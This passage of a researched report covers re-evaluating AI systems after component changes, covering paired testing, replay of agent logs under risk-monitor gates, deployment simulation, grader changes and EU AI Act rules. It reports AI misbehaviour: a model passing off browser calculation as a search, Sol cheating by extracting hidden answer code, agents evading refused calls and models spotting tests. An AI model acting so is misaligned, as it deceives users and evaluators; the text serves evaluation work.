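In November 2026 Srivastava proposed an *Evidence Validity Register* that brings the four steps together. Each entry records a result's configuration, tested conditions, date, owner and review date, along with the components the result depends on. The assessor rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral, and each change as a patch, minor or major. A default table then gives the change's effect on the result.

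| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Void |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the result still holds. Until a stated deadline, a result due for a retest can still support the system's existing permission to operate, but it can't justify giving the system more authority, such as a higher refund limit. A void result no longer supports the claim, and whoever authorised the system has to reconsider the authorisation.

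If an entry declares no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't catch incomplete lists. If the shop lists the model and the payment server but forgets the retriever, the entry stays valid when the retriever changes. The shop can look for such omissions by breaking each component on purpose. If making the retriever return random documents changes a result, that result depends on the retriever. If the result doesn't change, it may still depend on the retriever. BARBICAN's arbitrator also seemed unimportant until its developers replaced another stage as well.

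Judging the size of a change is harder. The July 2025 update to Grok added a few lines of instructions, so an engineer who judged by line count would call it a patch. The default table would then not have required a review unless the assessor had rated the prompt as critical.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics research, suggests a better way to judge the size of a change. It recommends targeted tests after minor changes, but considers re-evaluating the whole system when a change affects the robot's body, its physical authority, its exposure to hazards or its core behaviour. New instructions about tone affect a chatbot's core behaviour, so the Grok update would count as major. The survey also treats new users, new tasks and newly discovered hazards as changes, even if every file stays the same. Whether a change is a "substantial modification" in law is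 a separate question.

The register is one researcher's proposal, and nobody has validated it. Srivastava describes the default table as illustrative, not derived from data, and doesn't know how much work the records would take at scale. For the demonstration on the invented refund agent, Srivastava chose dependencies that would reproduce an already published table. The demonstration therefore shows that the rules can be applied consistently, but not that they identify the right tests.

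### Replacing parts of the refund agent

The same approach gives the shop a table much like the one for car chips. Here each replacement counts as a major change.

| Earlier result | New classifier | New retriever | New language model | New payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure and attack rates of the complete agent | Void | Void | Void | Retest |
| Classifier's error rates | Void | Valid | Review | Valid |
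| Retriever's accuracy | Review | Void | Review | Valid |
| No payment above £100 | Valid | Valid | Valid | Void |
| No double payment after a timeout | Valid | Valid | Void | Void |
| **Severe conditions to run again** | All three attackers; very long messages; peak load; classifier offline | Last year's policy; retriever outage; planted instructions; orders 29, 30 and 31 days old | All | Refunds of £100 and just over; late confirmation; peak load; old policy with payment check off |

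Replacing the model invalidates the double-payment test result, because the model may control whether a request is resent after a timeout. Ordinary code enforces the £100 limit, so that result still holds.

Replacing the model also affects the components that come before it. Customers respond to what the agent writes, so a new model changes the later messages that the classifier and the retriever process. The old error rates may still be right for the messages in the old tests, but a reviewer should compare those messages with ones from conversations with the new model.

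If the shop replaces its payment tool, it may not need to run the model again. If the new tool has the same description and gives the same replies, the model's input is unchanged, and the shop can replay the recorded payment requests through the new tool. The replay should include any wrongful requests that the old server blocked, because the old test would not show them as failures and the new tool might pay them. If the tool's description has changed, the model's input changes on every request, and the "retest" in the table becomes "void".

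Three of the four replacements invalidate the shop's most important result, the failure rate of the complete agent. The analysis mainly saves the shop from repeating tests of individual components and tests under some of the severe conditions.

### What an upgrade check missed

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic check on new versions of a component before installation, using a simulated robot arm with skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects. The check examines whether the rest of the system can still call the new version, whether existing safety rules cover it, whether its behaviour has got worse, and whether the system can still recover from a failure. It caught 18 of the 24 versions with planted faults and rejected none of the 18 sound versions.

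The six that escaped had small faults of two kinds. One kind raised the rate of anomalies by 0.04, just under the threshold of 0.05. The other lowered a recovery score from 0.82 to 0.76, which was within the permitted range. Qin and colleagues report that later stages caught both. One of these stages was *shadow deployment*, in which the new version receives live inputs but doesn't control the robot. The shop could do the same by giving a new agent copies of real requests and disconnecting its payment tool.

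In a separate experiment, 40% of the problems detected before activation showed up only in shadow deployment, including every case of unstable retries. Catching a problem after activation is less reassuring, because the system returned safely to the old version in only about 80% of attempts.

The researchers planted faults to violate the same properties that the check measures, which they acknowledge could make the check look better than it is. They didn't test faults that arise by accident when engineers retrain a model. The check accepted all 18 sound versions, but even if those had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with a false rejection rate of up to 15%.

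A stricter check would probably reject more sound versions. In another of the paper's experiments, the full process caught every faulty version but apparently also rejected 54% to 64% of the sound ones. The paper calls this figure a "false accept rate", but its explanation describes rejected versions, and the process accepted no faulty versions.

### Small changes that add up

Faults too small to fail the check can add up over several updates. If five updates each raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, the total increase would be 0.20, but a check that compared each version only with the one before would pass all five. Comparing each version with the last fully qualified one would catch the problem at the second update, when the increase reached 0.08.

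Srivastava's register doesn't account for many small patches and leaves each organisation to set a limit on them. The shop could base its limit on the margin left by its last qualification, about 2.3 unauthorised refunds a day. If each update might add 0.5 a day, the shop could accept four updates but would have to requalify the agent before the fifth.

Showing that an update adds no more than 0.5 failures a day, or 1 in 20,000 requests, would take about 60,000 tests without a failure. A fresh qualification of the complete agent takes about 3,000 and covers all the accumulated updates together. Adding up the effects of separate updates can also give the wrong total, because two changes that are harmless alone can do damage together, as they did in BARBICAN. The shop would do better to set a simple limit, such as a full requalification after every four updates or every three months, whichever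 comes first.

### When to rerun everything

Impact analysis is worth doing only if

cost of the tests it saves > cost of the analysis + chance of wrongly skipping a test × resulting loss.

Suppose the shop can rerun its 4,056 automated requests for 10 pence each, or about £400, and a day of an engineer's analysis costs £500. The analysis would cost more than it saved even if it showed that the shop needed to rerun none of them.

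Suppose instead that a two-week exercise with human attackers costs £12,000, and the same £500 analysis shows that half of it is unnecessary, saving £6,000. If there is a 2% chance that the analysis is wrong and the shop misses a fault that costs it £50,000, the expected loss is £1,000, so the analysis is still worthwhile. If that chance were above 11%, the shop should run the whole exercise.

Chip makers have more reason to be selective about which tests they repeat. For the highest grade of car chip, the temperature cycling test takes a chip from −55°C to 150°C and back 2,000 times, and Novacek and colleagues note that the tested chips must not be reused. Software tests use only computing power and time. The checks in Qin and colleagues' experiment took about 7 milliseconds per version in a simple simulation and 2 to 5 seconds in a more realistic one.

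The shop could therefore run its whole automated suite after every change, including patches, and use impact analysis to decide when to repeat tests that need human attackers or deliberate faults in the live service. Rerunning the whole suite can also reveal dependencies that nobody declared. For example, if a new payment tool changes the agent's answers about gift cards, the shop will find out only if it reruns the gift-card tests.

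## Comparing the changed system with its predecessor

After the shop reruns its tests, it has results for both the old and new agents. It can check its limit on unauthorised refunds using the new results alone, but it needs to compare both sets to see whether the change made anything worse, and on which requests.

### Testing both versions on the same cases

Suppose the shop sends the same 2,000 deceptive requests to both versions, and each version pays out wrongly on 40 of them, or 2%.

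| | New version correct | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version correct** | 1,935 | 25 |
| **Old version fails** | 25 | 15 |

The failure rates are equal, but the new version fails on 25 requests that the old one handled correctly. Someone should read these cases, which engineers call *regressions*. If all 25 concern gift cards, fraudsters could exploit the weakness as soon as they notice it.

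Equal rates in a test don't guarantee equal rates in use. With b regressions and c fixed failures among n cases, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase in the failure rate is approximately

(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

For the shop, this is 1.645 × √50 / 2,000 ≈ 0.0058, or 0.58 percentage points. If the shop had tested each version on a separate set of 2,000 requests and found the same two rates, the bound would have been 0.73 points, because one set might have been harder than the other.

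The shop should decide how large an increase it will tolerate before it sees the results. If 2% of its 10,000 daily requests are deceptive, an increase of 0.5 points on those requests means one more unauthorised refund a day. If the shop tolerates no more than that, the new version doesn't pass, because the increase could be as large as 0.58 points. Testing about 2,700 requests with the same proportions would lower that upper limit to 0.5. But a new version that was just as good as the old one would pass a test of that size only about half the time, because chance often produces a few more regressions than fixes. For an 80% chance of passing, the shop would need about 6,200 requests.

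The formula fails when the two versions almost never disagree. If no result changes, the formula gives a bound of zero, so the shop should instead use the zero-failure bound of about 3/n on the regression rate.

### "No significant difference" and "no worse"

Teams often report that an update made no significant difference. A significance test assumes that the two versions are equally good unless the results strongly contradict this. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired results, uses only the cases whose outcome changed, and it gives a significant result if they split between improvements and regressions more unevenly than coin tosses usually would. If 25 cases improved and 25 got worse, the test shows no significant difference even though 50 outcomes changed.

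A small test will also usually find no significant difference, even if the new version is much worse. If 100 requests produce 4 regressions and 1 fix, the difference isn't significant, because five fair coin tosses come out at least that uneven 37.5% of the time. But the failure rate could still have risen by more than 6 percentage points. A team that wanted its update approved could therefore get a non-significant result by testing fewer requests.

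A *non-inferiority test* instead assumes that the new version is worse by at least the tolerance, and the version passes only if the results rule this out. A version can pass either kind of test and fail the other.

| Requests | Regressions | Fixed | Significant increase? | Upper bound on increase | Within 0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 | No | about 6.6 points | Not shown |
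| 2,000 | 25 | 25 | No | 0.58 points | Not shown |
| 100,000 | 300 | 200 | Yes | 0.14 points | Shown |

In the last row, the new version is almost certainly worse, but by too little to matter under the shop's tolerance.

Some release checks put the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the release. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a check that an Italian consultancy uses for systems that answer from retrieved documents. It calculates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than 3 points below the old one's. By default, it blocks the release if that probability is at least 80%, requires manual review if it is at least 50% but below 80%, and otherwise lets the release through unless another check has failed. It could therefore accept a version with a 49% chance of being more than 3 points worse. Even if the margin were reduced to 0.5 points,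 the probability for the shop's 2,000 requests would be about 13%, so the check would accept the version that failed the non-inferiority test.

In simulations where the new version was worse, the consultancy's "decision-grade" settings let it through 22% to 35% of the time, compared with 29% to 42% for a naive check. Zeloni and colleagues treat the two runs as independent even when they share cases, and call this conservative because it exaggerates the uncertainty. With the default thresholds, though, extra uncertainty moves the probability towards 50%, which can turn a block into a manual review but can hardly turn an acceptance into one.

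### Differences between identical runs

Because the language model samples its words, some of the shop's 50 changed results may not be due to the update. The shop can estimate how many by running the old version twice on the same 2,000 requests. If the two runs disagree on 45 requests, the update has probably changed very little. If they disagree on only 4, the update has changed the agent's behaviour on dozens of requests, even though the old and new versions fail equally often.

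*Exact on Paper* (2026) uses this idea to check changes to the software that serves a model. The 90% interval for the change in accuracy must lie within one percentage point of zero, which amounts to a one-sided 95% test in each direction. The share of answers whose grade changes must also be no more than 0.5 points above the share that changes between repeated runs of the old configuration. The verdict can be "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". Two configurations that used FP8, a compact 8-bit number format, passed on accuracy but failed on changed answers, which means that some right answers had become wrong and about as many wrong answers had become right.

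The check also failed a server whose only change was a restart. Each pair of the three restarted copies disagreed on between 0.74% and 1.83% of answers. When the researchers compared one copy with the other two, those two happened to be the pair that agreed most, so the comparison underestimated the ordinary variation. *Exact on Paper* therefore recommends at least three reference runs, some with the requests in a different order, because live traffic also reorders requests.

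### Why attacks need a fresh search

Attacks can become outdated when a component changes, as the jailbreaks did when researchers added a retriever. Paired testing on old attacks favours the new version, because those attacks were chosen only for having worked against the old one.

If 100 of 1,000 possible tricks work on each version of a system, and 30 work on both, a fraudster starting from scratch will find the two versions equally easy to cheat. But if testers find 50 tricks that work on the old version and replay them on the new one, only about 15 will succeed, so the update will appear to have stopped 70% of attacks. If the testers had instead found tricks that work on the new version and replayed them on the old one, the old version would have looked better by the same amount.

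A fair comparison gives an attacker the same budget against each version and lets them adapt to its replies. Each attempt depends on the ones before it, so testers should count each whole search as one trial. If 12 of 30 independent searches succeed against each version, the upper bound on the increase in success rate is about 21 percentage points. A test this size can reveal a serious loss of protection but can't show that any increase is within a tolerance of half a point. Replaying the old attacks is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and any attack that succeeds is a real failure.

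### Replaying logged episodes

The shop also has records of the old agent at work. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much these records can show about a change before deployment. In its main example, a monitor scores the risk of each of an agent's tool calls, and a gate uses the score to allow the call, stop the episode, or refuse the call and let the agent try something else. The old gate allowed every call, and the operator wants a stricter one.

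The method goes through each logged episode and works out what the new gate would have done at every step, until the first step where it would have acted differently. This sorts the episodes into three groups:

- **Agreeing:** the new gate never acts differently, so the logged outcome still holds.
- **Stopped:** the new gate ends the episode. The log shows everything up to that point, and the operator declares how to count what follows.
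- **Continuing:** the new gate acts differently and the agent carries on. The log usually doesn't show what happens next, so the operator has to rerun the episode from that point or calculate the best and worst possible results.

The probability of harm under the new gate is the sum of the contributions from the three groups.

In the paper's toy example, an episode consists of four tool calls with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate with a threshold of 0.94 allows the first two calls, as the old gate did, and acts on the third. (With a threshold of 0.98, it would allow all four, and the episode would be an agreeing one.)

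If the gate stops the episode, the operator has to decide how to score the stop, because the log contains no stops. Zhao and colleagues count the task as failed, include any harm and expense from before the stop, and assume no harm after it. The score therefore depends on when the harm occurred. The new gate would have acted too late to prevent damage from the second call, but it would have prevented damage from the fourth. The operator can't tell these cases apart using a log that records only whether the episode caused harm.

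If the gate instead refuses the third call and lets the agent retry, the agent might give up, find a safe alternative, or try to get the same result in a less noticeable way. To find out, the operator can restore a saved copy of the agent's working environment from just before the third call and run the agent from there. Without a rerun, the operator can't tell how likely harm would be.

Saved copies take up space, but testing a threshold gate requires them only just before calls that score higher than every earlier call, because only those calls can be the first one blocked. For example, if the fourth call scores no higher than the third, any threshold gate that would block the fourth would already have blocked the third, so testers don't need a copy from just before the fourth.

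### The 7,200-episode experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on an agent that used a command line in a sandbox. They counted an episode as harmful if the agent executed a command that violated a declared policy. They used one log of 7,200 episodes to predict the effect of two gates that refuse risky calls and let the agent retry. They fixed the predictions before reading the live results.

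| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a blocked call | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, after reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate, live | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, after reruns and live | Declined | Approved |

A gate could be approved only if harm was at most 25% and task success was at least 37%, both with 95% confidence. The log alone was not enough to decide either case. Rerunning only the episodes with a blocked call, starting at the block, led to the same decisions as the live tests.

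Simpler methods did worse. Treating every refusal as a stop ignored the harm that the agent did after retrying, so it gave Gate 1 a harm rate of 24.5%, just low enough for approval if taken at face value. Ignoring the gates altogether gave a rate of 34.5% for both gates.

The reruns used 15% of the agent calls that Zhao and colleagues used to test both gates live, but that live test was larger than necessary. A fairer comparison is with a live test just large enough to reach both correct decisions 90% of the time, a size the researchers calculated afterwards. The reruns used half as many calls as that test would need. Both figures exclude the work of producing the log, but a company with an agent already in service has a log anyway.

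Across four such experiments, including one with an airline booking agent, the live harm rate was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than predicted. These errors are small, but they all made the change look safer than it was, so an operator whose result is close to the limit should allow for them. The paper gives a way to calculate when they matter. If a share m of episodes needs a rerun, and the estimated chance of harm in those episodes could be off by γ, the overall harm rate could be off by m × γ. For Gate 2, m was about 0.35 and the predicted rate was 9.2 points below the limit, so γ would have to reach about 26 points for an unsafe gate to appear safe. If the predicted rate had been 24%, a γ of 3 points would have been enough.

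Running more episodes of the same kind can't make up for details missing from the log. For a gate that stops episodes, the lowest harm ceiling Zhao and colleagues could certify from 300 episodes was 6.4% when the log recorded harm at each step and 15.9% when it didn't. Without the timing, they had to assume that harm came before the stop whenever that was possible. A company that plans to tighten its gate later should therefore record the timing of harm now.

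### What replay assumes

One assumption behind replay is that nothing else changes, so that the model, the tools, the users and the serving software all behave as they did when the company made the log. Testers can't confirm this from the log. The faults in Anthropic's serving software in 2025 would have violated the assumption even though the model's name stayed the same.

The other assumption is that the agent doesn't anticipate the change. When Zhao and colleagues announced the gate in the agent's prompt, the agent abandoned 181 of 400 tasks, more than replay had predicted. Their agent could learn of the gate only from the prompt, but real fraudsters will find out about a new check by testing it or reading about it on a forum.

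Reruns must also start from the state the new component will inherit. In another experiment, a second agent took over the files that the first had been working on, and the live harm rate was 11.5%. Tests that started from the actual handover predicted about 11.8%, while tests that gave the second agent clean files predicted 17.8%.

The refund agent's conversations would be harder to restore than a folder of files. If the shop installs a stricter classifier that ends a conversation when it detects an attack, the shop can do most of the analysis by replaying logged conversations. If the classifier asks the customer to rephrase, the shop needs the customer's next message, which it can only simulate. A more lenient classifier creates the same problem, because the log doesn't show what would have followed the messages that the old one blocked.

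Evaluators can learn almost nothing from replay when the language model is replaced. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the old model reproduced all 99 logged episodes when run again with the same inputs and random seeds, but a new model reproduced none. The experiments used only two sizes of one open model family, and none of the agents was trying to evade oversight. The method is promising for changes to gates in systems that companies can save and restore, but it doesn't yet reduce the work of evaluating new models.

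### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI has a cheaper way to preview a new model, which is to rerun only one reply in each past conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Pick a random user message from recent conversations with the old model, and keep everything up to and including that message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
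3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use an automated grader to count known kinds of misbehaviour, and take their frequency as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests forecasts of model behaviour on several releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might have been 15 in 100,000.

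The simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a comparison was possible. Predictions from OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts were correct in 7 of 13, about as often as guessing.

The simulation had more trouble beating a forecast that assumed the old rates would continue. For GPT-5.4, it was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall. Many rates had hardly changed, and for those the simulation mostly added error. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially. The simulation is still useful because a developer can't know beforehand which rates will change, but a small predicted change may only be an error in the simulation.

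The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations and compared them with its real replies. The differences showed that the simulated environment, not a change in what users asked, caused most of the largest errors. If the environment had been simulated perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Other developers could run this control with the old model before a release to see how far to trust the simulation.

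The method also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 99% to 100% of traditional tests.

### What the simulation can't show

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that frequency, a service with a billion messages a day would still produce about 5,000 failures daily.

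Generating only one reply leaves out the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments were preliminary. The omission could matter a great deal for the shop, because some customers get a wrongful refund only by persisting after a refusal. The earlier messages in each conversation also come from people talking to the old model. If the new model can do more, people will ask it for different things, and attackers will look for its particular weaknesses. OpenAI therefore presents the method as a supplement to red-teaming.

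The study excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts are less informative about those. OpenAI was also evaluating its own method. The researchers fixed the main GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the real rates, though they had updated their software after the model's release. Outsiders without access to OpenAI's conversations can use WildChat, a public collection, but using it raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

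Agents that use tools need more preparation, because a candidate model shouldn't send real refunds or delete real files during a test. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools, using the original conversation, the relevant code, past tool replies and read-only access to some services. A third model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had been guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these extra resources.

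### When the grader changes

Every comparison so far assumes that the same judge graded both versions. A new judge can change the measured failure rate even if the agent stays the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, treat this as a problem of measurement validity. They found that a newer or larger judge isn't necessarily better. Among the upgrades they compared within two model families, only the step from a very small model to a slightly larger one brought a robust improvement.

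Replacing the judge can shift scores enough to change a decision. *Agent Capsules* (2026) reports that Claude Opus gave a score of 0.725 where GPT-4o gave about 0.90 to nearly identical material. If the pass mark were 0.8, the material would pass with GPT-4o as judge and fail with Claude Opus. A supplier can also change the judge without being asked. Yang (2026) reports in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that the provider served a model version he hadn't requested for 50 of the 112 batches in an experiment, which overturned a rule he had set in advance for the analysis.

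A grader is therefore a configured system that needs its own qualification. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş describe a protocol by Yan and Sun (*Automated Software Engineering*, 2027) for AI systems that decide whether software is good enough to release. Yan and Sun would qualify the grader's declared configuration, including its thresholds and what happens when it fails to answer. The main statistic is the *gate flip rate*, which, as its name suggests, concerns how often the release decision reverses. This is more useful than an average difference in scores, because a shift of 0.17 doesn't change the decision when replies score far from the threshold.

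Zeloni and colleagues apply a similar rule. They check the judge against at least 100 human-labelled cases before it can influence important decisions, and they consider that check invalid once the judge model is replaced. Their results show the need for checking, since on the same answers a cheap judge was barely better than chance at detecting claims that the documents didn't support, although its output was always in the correct format.

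If the shop has to replace its grader and its agent at the same time, it should have the new grader judge the old agent's saved replies too.

| Failures in 2,000 cases | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 40 | 20 |
| New agent | not graded | 30 |

When the new grader judges both agents, the new agent does worse, with 30 failures to the old agent's 20. Comparing its 30 failures with the 40 that the old grader found in the old agent's replies suggests that the new agent is better, but that comparison mixes two graders. People still need to label some of the old agent's replies, because the new grader may be missing failures that the old one caught.

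A change in grading can shift some systems' scores more than others. In June 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same data.

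| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which is sensible for measuring what the model accomplishes within the rules but may understate what it could do if it didn't cheat. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

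The scoring rule affects a model's result only if the model cheats, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Even if METR scored Sol and its predecessor by the same rule, the size of the apparent improvement would depend on the rule. METR also suspects that the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. An assessor comparing two such models should therefore report how often each one cheated and compare them under every scoring rule a reader might reasonably prefer.

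## When laws and company policies require re-evaluation

Engineers can work out which results a change puts in doubt, but laws and company policies determine when someone must re-test, what they must test and who approves the outcome. The triggers vary considerably. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must reassess a high-risk system after an unplanned change that affects its compliance. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves to the next stage of development, and Google DeepMind tests at regular intervals with a safety margin between tests.

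### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and safety components of certain regulated products. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness, data and human oversight. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because refunds aren't a listed use, but an AI system that the shop used to rank job applicants would be.

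Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, sets out how the Act treats later changes. Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market is a *substantial modification* if it meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

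Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment. Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general guidance on product rules, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests of aspects that the modification doesn't affect. This is close to the nuclear engineers' rule on modified equipment, and the provider has the same difficulty showing that something is unaffected.

It is unclear how much a change has to matter before it requires re-evaluation. The definition covers changes if compliance "is affected" as a result, while the explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page covers any change that "may affect" compliance. Neither phrase is limited to changes for the worse. The Blue Guide is narrower because it requires a new kind of hazard or a higher level of risk. The broadest reading would cover almost any new component, while the narrowest would exclude a classifier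 that simply worked better.

The shop has some time to prepare because the Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 amendment of the Act, delayed the high-risk duties. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by product rules. Official guidance has been slow. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. The guidelines on substantial modification had not yet appeared in June, when Schnurr was writing.

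The provider initially decides whether a change is substantial, and national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules. For recruitment systems, Article 43(2) lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. If another party makes the substantial modification, that party becomes the provider. A shop that bought its hiring system and then installed its own retriever could take on all the supplier's duties. The supplier would have to give the shop the necessary information and reasonable technical access.

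### A replaced classifier and a replaced retriever

Suppose the hiring system uses a language model to rank CVs against a job profile. A safeguard classifier removes CVs with hidden instructions, such as white text with the command to rank the applicant first. A retriever finds the profile for each job. The provider planned no changes to the classifier or the retriever, so replacing either meets the first condition. The second condition might apply as follows.

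| Change | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier makes the same decisions on all the tests | Probably not | No sign that compliance is affected |
| New classifier misses more hidden instructions | Probably | The system is less robust |
| New classifier misses fewer, but wrongly removes more older applicants | Probably | Accuracy falls for one group |
| New retriever returns the same profiles faster | Probably not | The model's input is the same |
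| New retriever also searches staff performance reviews | Probably | The provider never tested the system on this data |
| Old retriever, but managers use the system for promotions | Probably | The purpose has changed |

In each of the first three cases, the provider installs a new classifier, and it can find out which case applies only by testing. It therefore has to do much of the re-evaluation before it knows whether the law requires it.

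Schnurr wants the official guidance to address such changes. He proposes a list of changes that may affect compliance, including new data sources and tools, replaced guardrails, reconfigured filters and altered safety thresholds. He leaves open whether it counts when a supplier replaces the underlying language model, even if this significantly affects the system's accuracy, because the initial assessment might have anticipated it. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the supporters of the research series. Companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition, though Schnurr presents the views as his own.

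### When a modified system becomes a new one

Recital 128 treats a substantially modified system as a new system. The Ship of Theseus is a similar puzzle in philosophy. Its owners replace its planks one at a time until no originals are left, and people disagree about whether it is still the same ship.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups and explanations of what would have changed a patient's priority. The hospital's engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. Accuracy remains stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

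Ferrario would compare three things: what the system is for, the requirements it must meet to count as working properly, and how well it meets them. The system remains the same if all three are unchanged, even if some of its parts are new. In the hospital case, the fairness constraints and explanations changed the requirements, so the system is new unless the provider had planned those changes. The test fits the AI Act well because the Act's criteria also concern purpose and requirements, not the number of parts replaced. Ferrario proposes the test to make such judgements easier to inspect and hasn't validated it as a compliance procedure.

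Requiring the system to perform at exactly the same level seems too strict, because even an unchanged system can score differently in two test runs. Allowing a tolerance brings back the problem of the ship, because losses that are each within the tolerance can add up. Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, though he acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden.

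The legal test can also miss changes in how several systems work together. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if the patient deteriorates afterwards. The alarm is less sensitive for patients whom the first system rates as low-risk. The first system's provider then releases a planned update that makes the risk scores more accurate. If the update moves some patients from high to low risk, their vital signs will have to be worse before the alarm alerts staff, although nobody has changed the alarm system or tested it with the new scores. It may be that neither provider has made a substantial modification, and it isn't clear who should retest the combination.

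### Changes approved in advance

Under the AI Act, a provider can avoid a new assessment by planning a change from the start. The Act's definition of substantial modification excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. Article 43(4) also exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. When an engineer installs a new classifier, the system hasn't learned the change itself, so the provider would have to rely on the exclusion in the definition.

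The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed procedure called a *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer submits the plan together with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. In an earlier version, described by Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, the manufacturer specified the changes it expected and a protocol for making them safely. The current version has three parts, and a similar plan for the hiring system's classifier might look like this:

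- **Description of modifications.** The provider may install later versions of the classifier that detects hidden instructions. The classifier must read the same CVs and have the same powers as before, with no new sources of data.
- **Modification protocol.** The provider sends 3,000 newly written CVs with hidden instructions through the complete system. It installs the new version only if none of these CVs reaches the shortlist and if wrongful removals of honest CVs rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points in any age group, with 95% confidence. Otherwise it keeps the old version.
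- **Impact assessment.** The main new risk is that applicants lose a chance of a job because of a false alarm, so a person checks every removed CV. The provider also considers how the change might interact with other planned changes.

The acceptance criteria matter most, because the provider commits to them before it has results to defend. If all 3,000 test attacks fail, it could claim with 95% confidence that hidden instructions succeed at most 1 time in 1,000, as long as real attacks resemble the test attacks.

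A chapter in a handbook on medical regulation, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example of a change such a plan can cover. A hospital uses an AI system to predict sepsis and begins recording two additional blood measurements. The manufacturer has already shown that these are valid inputs and described them in its protocol, so the hospital may retrain its copy with them.

The same chapter describes an improvement that goes beyond the plan. A laboratory has software that reads genetic test results from plants, animals and people. Further training makes it especially good at reading tests for the virus that causes COVID-19, and somebody wants to market it for that purpose. The narrower claim requires a higher standard of performance, so the change is significant and the software needs a new assessment.

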